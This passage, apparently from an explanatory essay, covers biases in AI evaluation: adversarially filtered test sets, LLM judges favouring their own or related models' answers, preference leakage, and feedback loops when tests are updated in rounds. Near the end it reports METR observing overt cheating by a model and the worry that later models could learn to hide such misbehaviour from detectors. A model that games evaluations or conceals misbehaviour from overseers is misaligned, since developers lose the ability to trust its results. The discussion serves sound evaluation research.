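Human accuracy also fell, by about ten percentage points with the strongest adversary. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove genuinely easy questions. Filtering can still be useful for training. In the first round of another test, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a model first trained on filtered SNLI data scored 65.1%, compared with 58.5% for one trained on the full data.

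The table also suggests that the choice of adversary affects comparisons between models. RoBERTa led BERT by 9.6 points when BERT was the adversary, but by 5.6 points when RoBERTa was.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that models A and B each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. Both fail on the same 120 questions, and each also fails on 80 that the other gets right. If the designers keep only the 200 questions that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although they are equally good. If the designers keep every question that either model failed, both score 29%. A third model, equally good but with different weaknesses, would still have an advantage over both.

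In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this with 18 models on four data sets. They filtered only the test questions and trained the evaluated models separately from the adversaries. When a model was also used as the adversary, it typically fell several places in the ranking, and it never rose. The models were small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the bias comes from how the filter selects questions, so it could affect larger models too.

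Even with the adversary excluded, the models' ranking varied with the choice of adversary. On one data set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. When scores are this close together and near chance, a few questions can change the ranking.

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. These questions may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. If 20 of the 1,000 questions in the example have a wrong answer key and model A answers them correctly, the grader counts all 20 as failures. Keeping only the 200 recorded failures raises the share of wrong keys from 2% to 10%. Flawed tasks were common in OpenAI's audit partly because it covered tasks that a model had often failed.

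Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a diverse group of models, which would spread the disadvantage more evenly. But this would not solve the problem of questions with disputed labels, because all of the stronger adversaries tended to keep them.

### Judges related to the models they score

Many tests have no answer key, so developers use a language model as the judge. Self-preference occurs when a judge gives its own answers higher scores than equally good answers from other models. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may be better and deserve the higher scores.

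Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate the two explanations. They collected 5,364 answers from nine language models and had both people and the same nine models score them. They then fitted this regression, along with a term for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness:

judge's score = a + b × human score + γ (if the answer is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from another model in the same family).

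The terms a and b allow each judge to be more lenient or less sensitive to quality than people are. A positive γ means self-preference, and a positive λ means a preference for related models. γ was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which means Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also treats the bias as possible in either direction.

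Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, consider another explanation for apparent self-preference. If a model gets a question wrong, it may also be unable to recognise the right answer. A judge that guesses will choose its own wrong answer half the time without favouring itself. They therefore compared how often a judge voted for its own inferior answer with how often it voted for an equally inferior answer from a different model. These are some of the results on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended questions:

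| Judge | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over votes for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Before this comparison, the smallest Qwen model seemed the most biased of the three, but its votes look like guesses. The largest made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured its own answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this comparison, only about half of the results remained statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a negative bias.

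A majority vote of three other language models determined which AlpacaEval answers were inferior, following the approach of *Beyond the Surface* (2025). If those models share the judge's preferences, part of the judge's bias would not appear in the results.

A judge can also favour a model that it never trained directly. In preference leakage, one language model writes training data for a student model, and the same model or a related one later judges the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained students on each set of answers, then used all three models to judge comparisons between the students.

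Their leakage score measures how far the related judge's win rate for a student lies above the average of the two judges' win rates, averaged over both students. If each judge gives its own student a win rate of 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%. For students based on Mistral 7B and trained on data from GPT-4o or Gemini, the results were:

| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Leakage score |
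|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The author had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

With GPT-4o and Llama as the pair, however, the scores were near zero (−0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students). This could mean that neither judge was biased, but the measure would also be near zero if both favoured the same student equally.

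Leakage also depended on the training method, falling from 23.6% to 5.2% when the related model only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing them. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a separately trained classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time. Style seems to be part of the reason for the leakage. In another test with GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style.

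Human verdicts can help correct a judge that is related to the models it tests. Li and colleagues used comparisons labelled by people to test several remedies for bias in GPT-4 as a judge of its student models. The best remedy adjusted GPT-4's scores using a separate set of data and reduced their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3. Prompting the judge differently did not help.

### When the selection repeats

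Each of these four problems becomes a loop when people use the latest model's results to update the test, grader or judge, and then use the updated version to build or select the next model. If designers filter a test with RoBERTa only once, the test may remain unfair to RoBERTa, but the unfairness doesn't grow. The same is true of a single audit, one set of excluded runs or one biased judge.

In the 500-task example, suppose the developers audit only the failures of each new model. They correct all the overly strict tests in the first audit, so they have nothing to correct in later ones. If later models still give wrong answers that the 20 lenient tests accept, their scores remain four points too high, so the loop gain is 1. If the developers loosen the strict tests so much that those tests also accept wrong answers, each round can add to the error.

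Repeated filtering can do more damage. Take the test with 1,000 questions and 20 wrong answer keys, and suppose the designers keep only the questions that the newest model fails. The first model fails 200 questions, as before, including the 20 with wrong keys. Each later model solves half of the remaining questions that have correct keys, while the 20 others always count as failures:

| Version of the test | Questions left | Share with a wrong key |
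|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 2% |
| After one round | 200 | 10% |
| After two rounds | 110 | 18% |
| After three rounds | 65 | 31% |

A perfect model would score only 69% on the last version. Developers who used it to choose between models could end up favouring the one that best reproduces its incorrect answer keys.

ANLI is a real test renewed in rounds. In each round, people wrote questions to fool the current adversary, and the designers retrained the adversary on all the questions so far before the next round. Because each round uses new questions, wrong answer keys need not accumulate as they do in the example, but the test still targets the adversary's weaknesses. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, the model behind the adversary in the second and third rounds, scored well below chance on both, while most other models scored at about chance. They caution that too few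 such data sets exist for firm conclusions.

For judges, Li and colleagues' results roughly indicate how much bias survives one further generation. A student trained directly on the judge's answers had a leakage score of 23.6%. When that student wrote the training data for a new one, the new student's score was still between 19.3% and 22.3%, or 82% to 94% of the original. The result covers one step with one pair of models, and the judge stayed the same. If developers also replaced the judge with the latest student, the system would resemble the self-rewarding models described earlier. If they trained each student to score well with the judge, they would also risk overoptimisation.

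Cheating detection can also become part of a feedback loop if developers train the next model to avoid whatever the detector flagged. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested OpenAI could also detect more serious problems. It would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to hide it. METR says ruling out hidden misbehaviour would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

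Developers can make these loops easier to detect by keeping a random sample of the original questions in every version of a test, whether or not the latest model can solve them, and having people check the answer keys. They can also have both the old and new judges score each new model, and have people judge a random sample of the same answers. If a new model improves only according to a judge related to it, the human verdicts can show whether the improvement is real.
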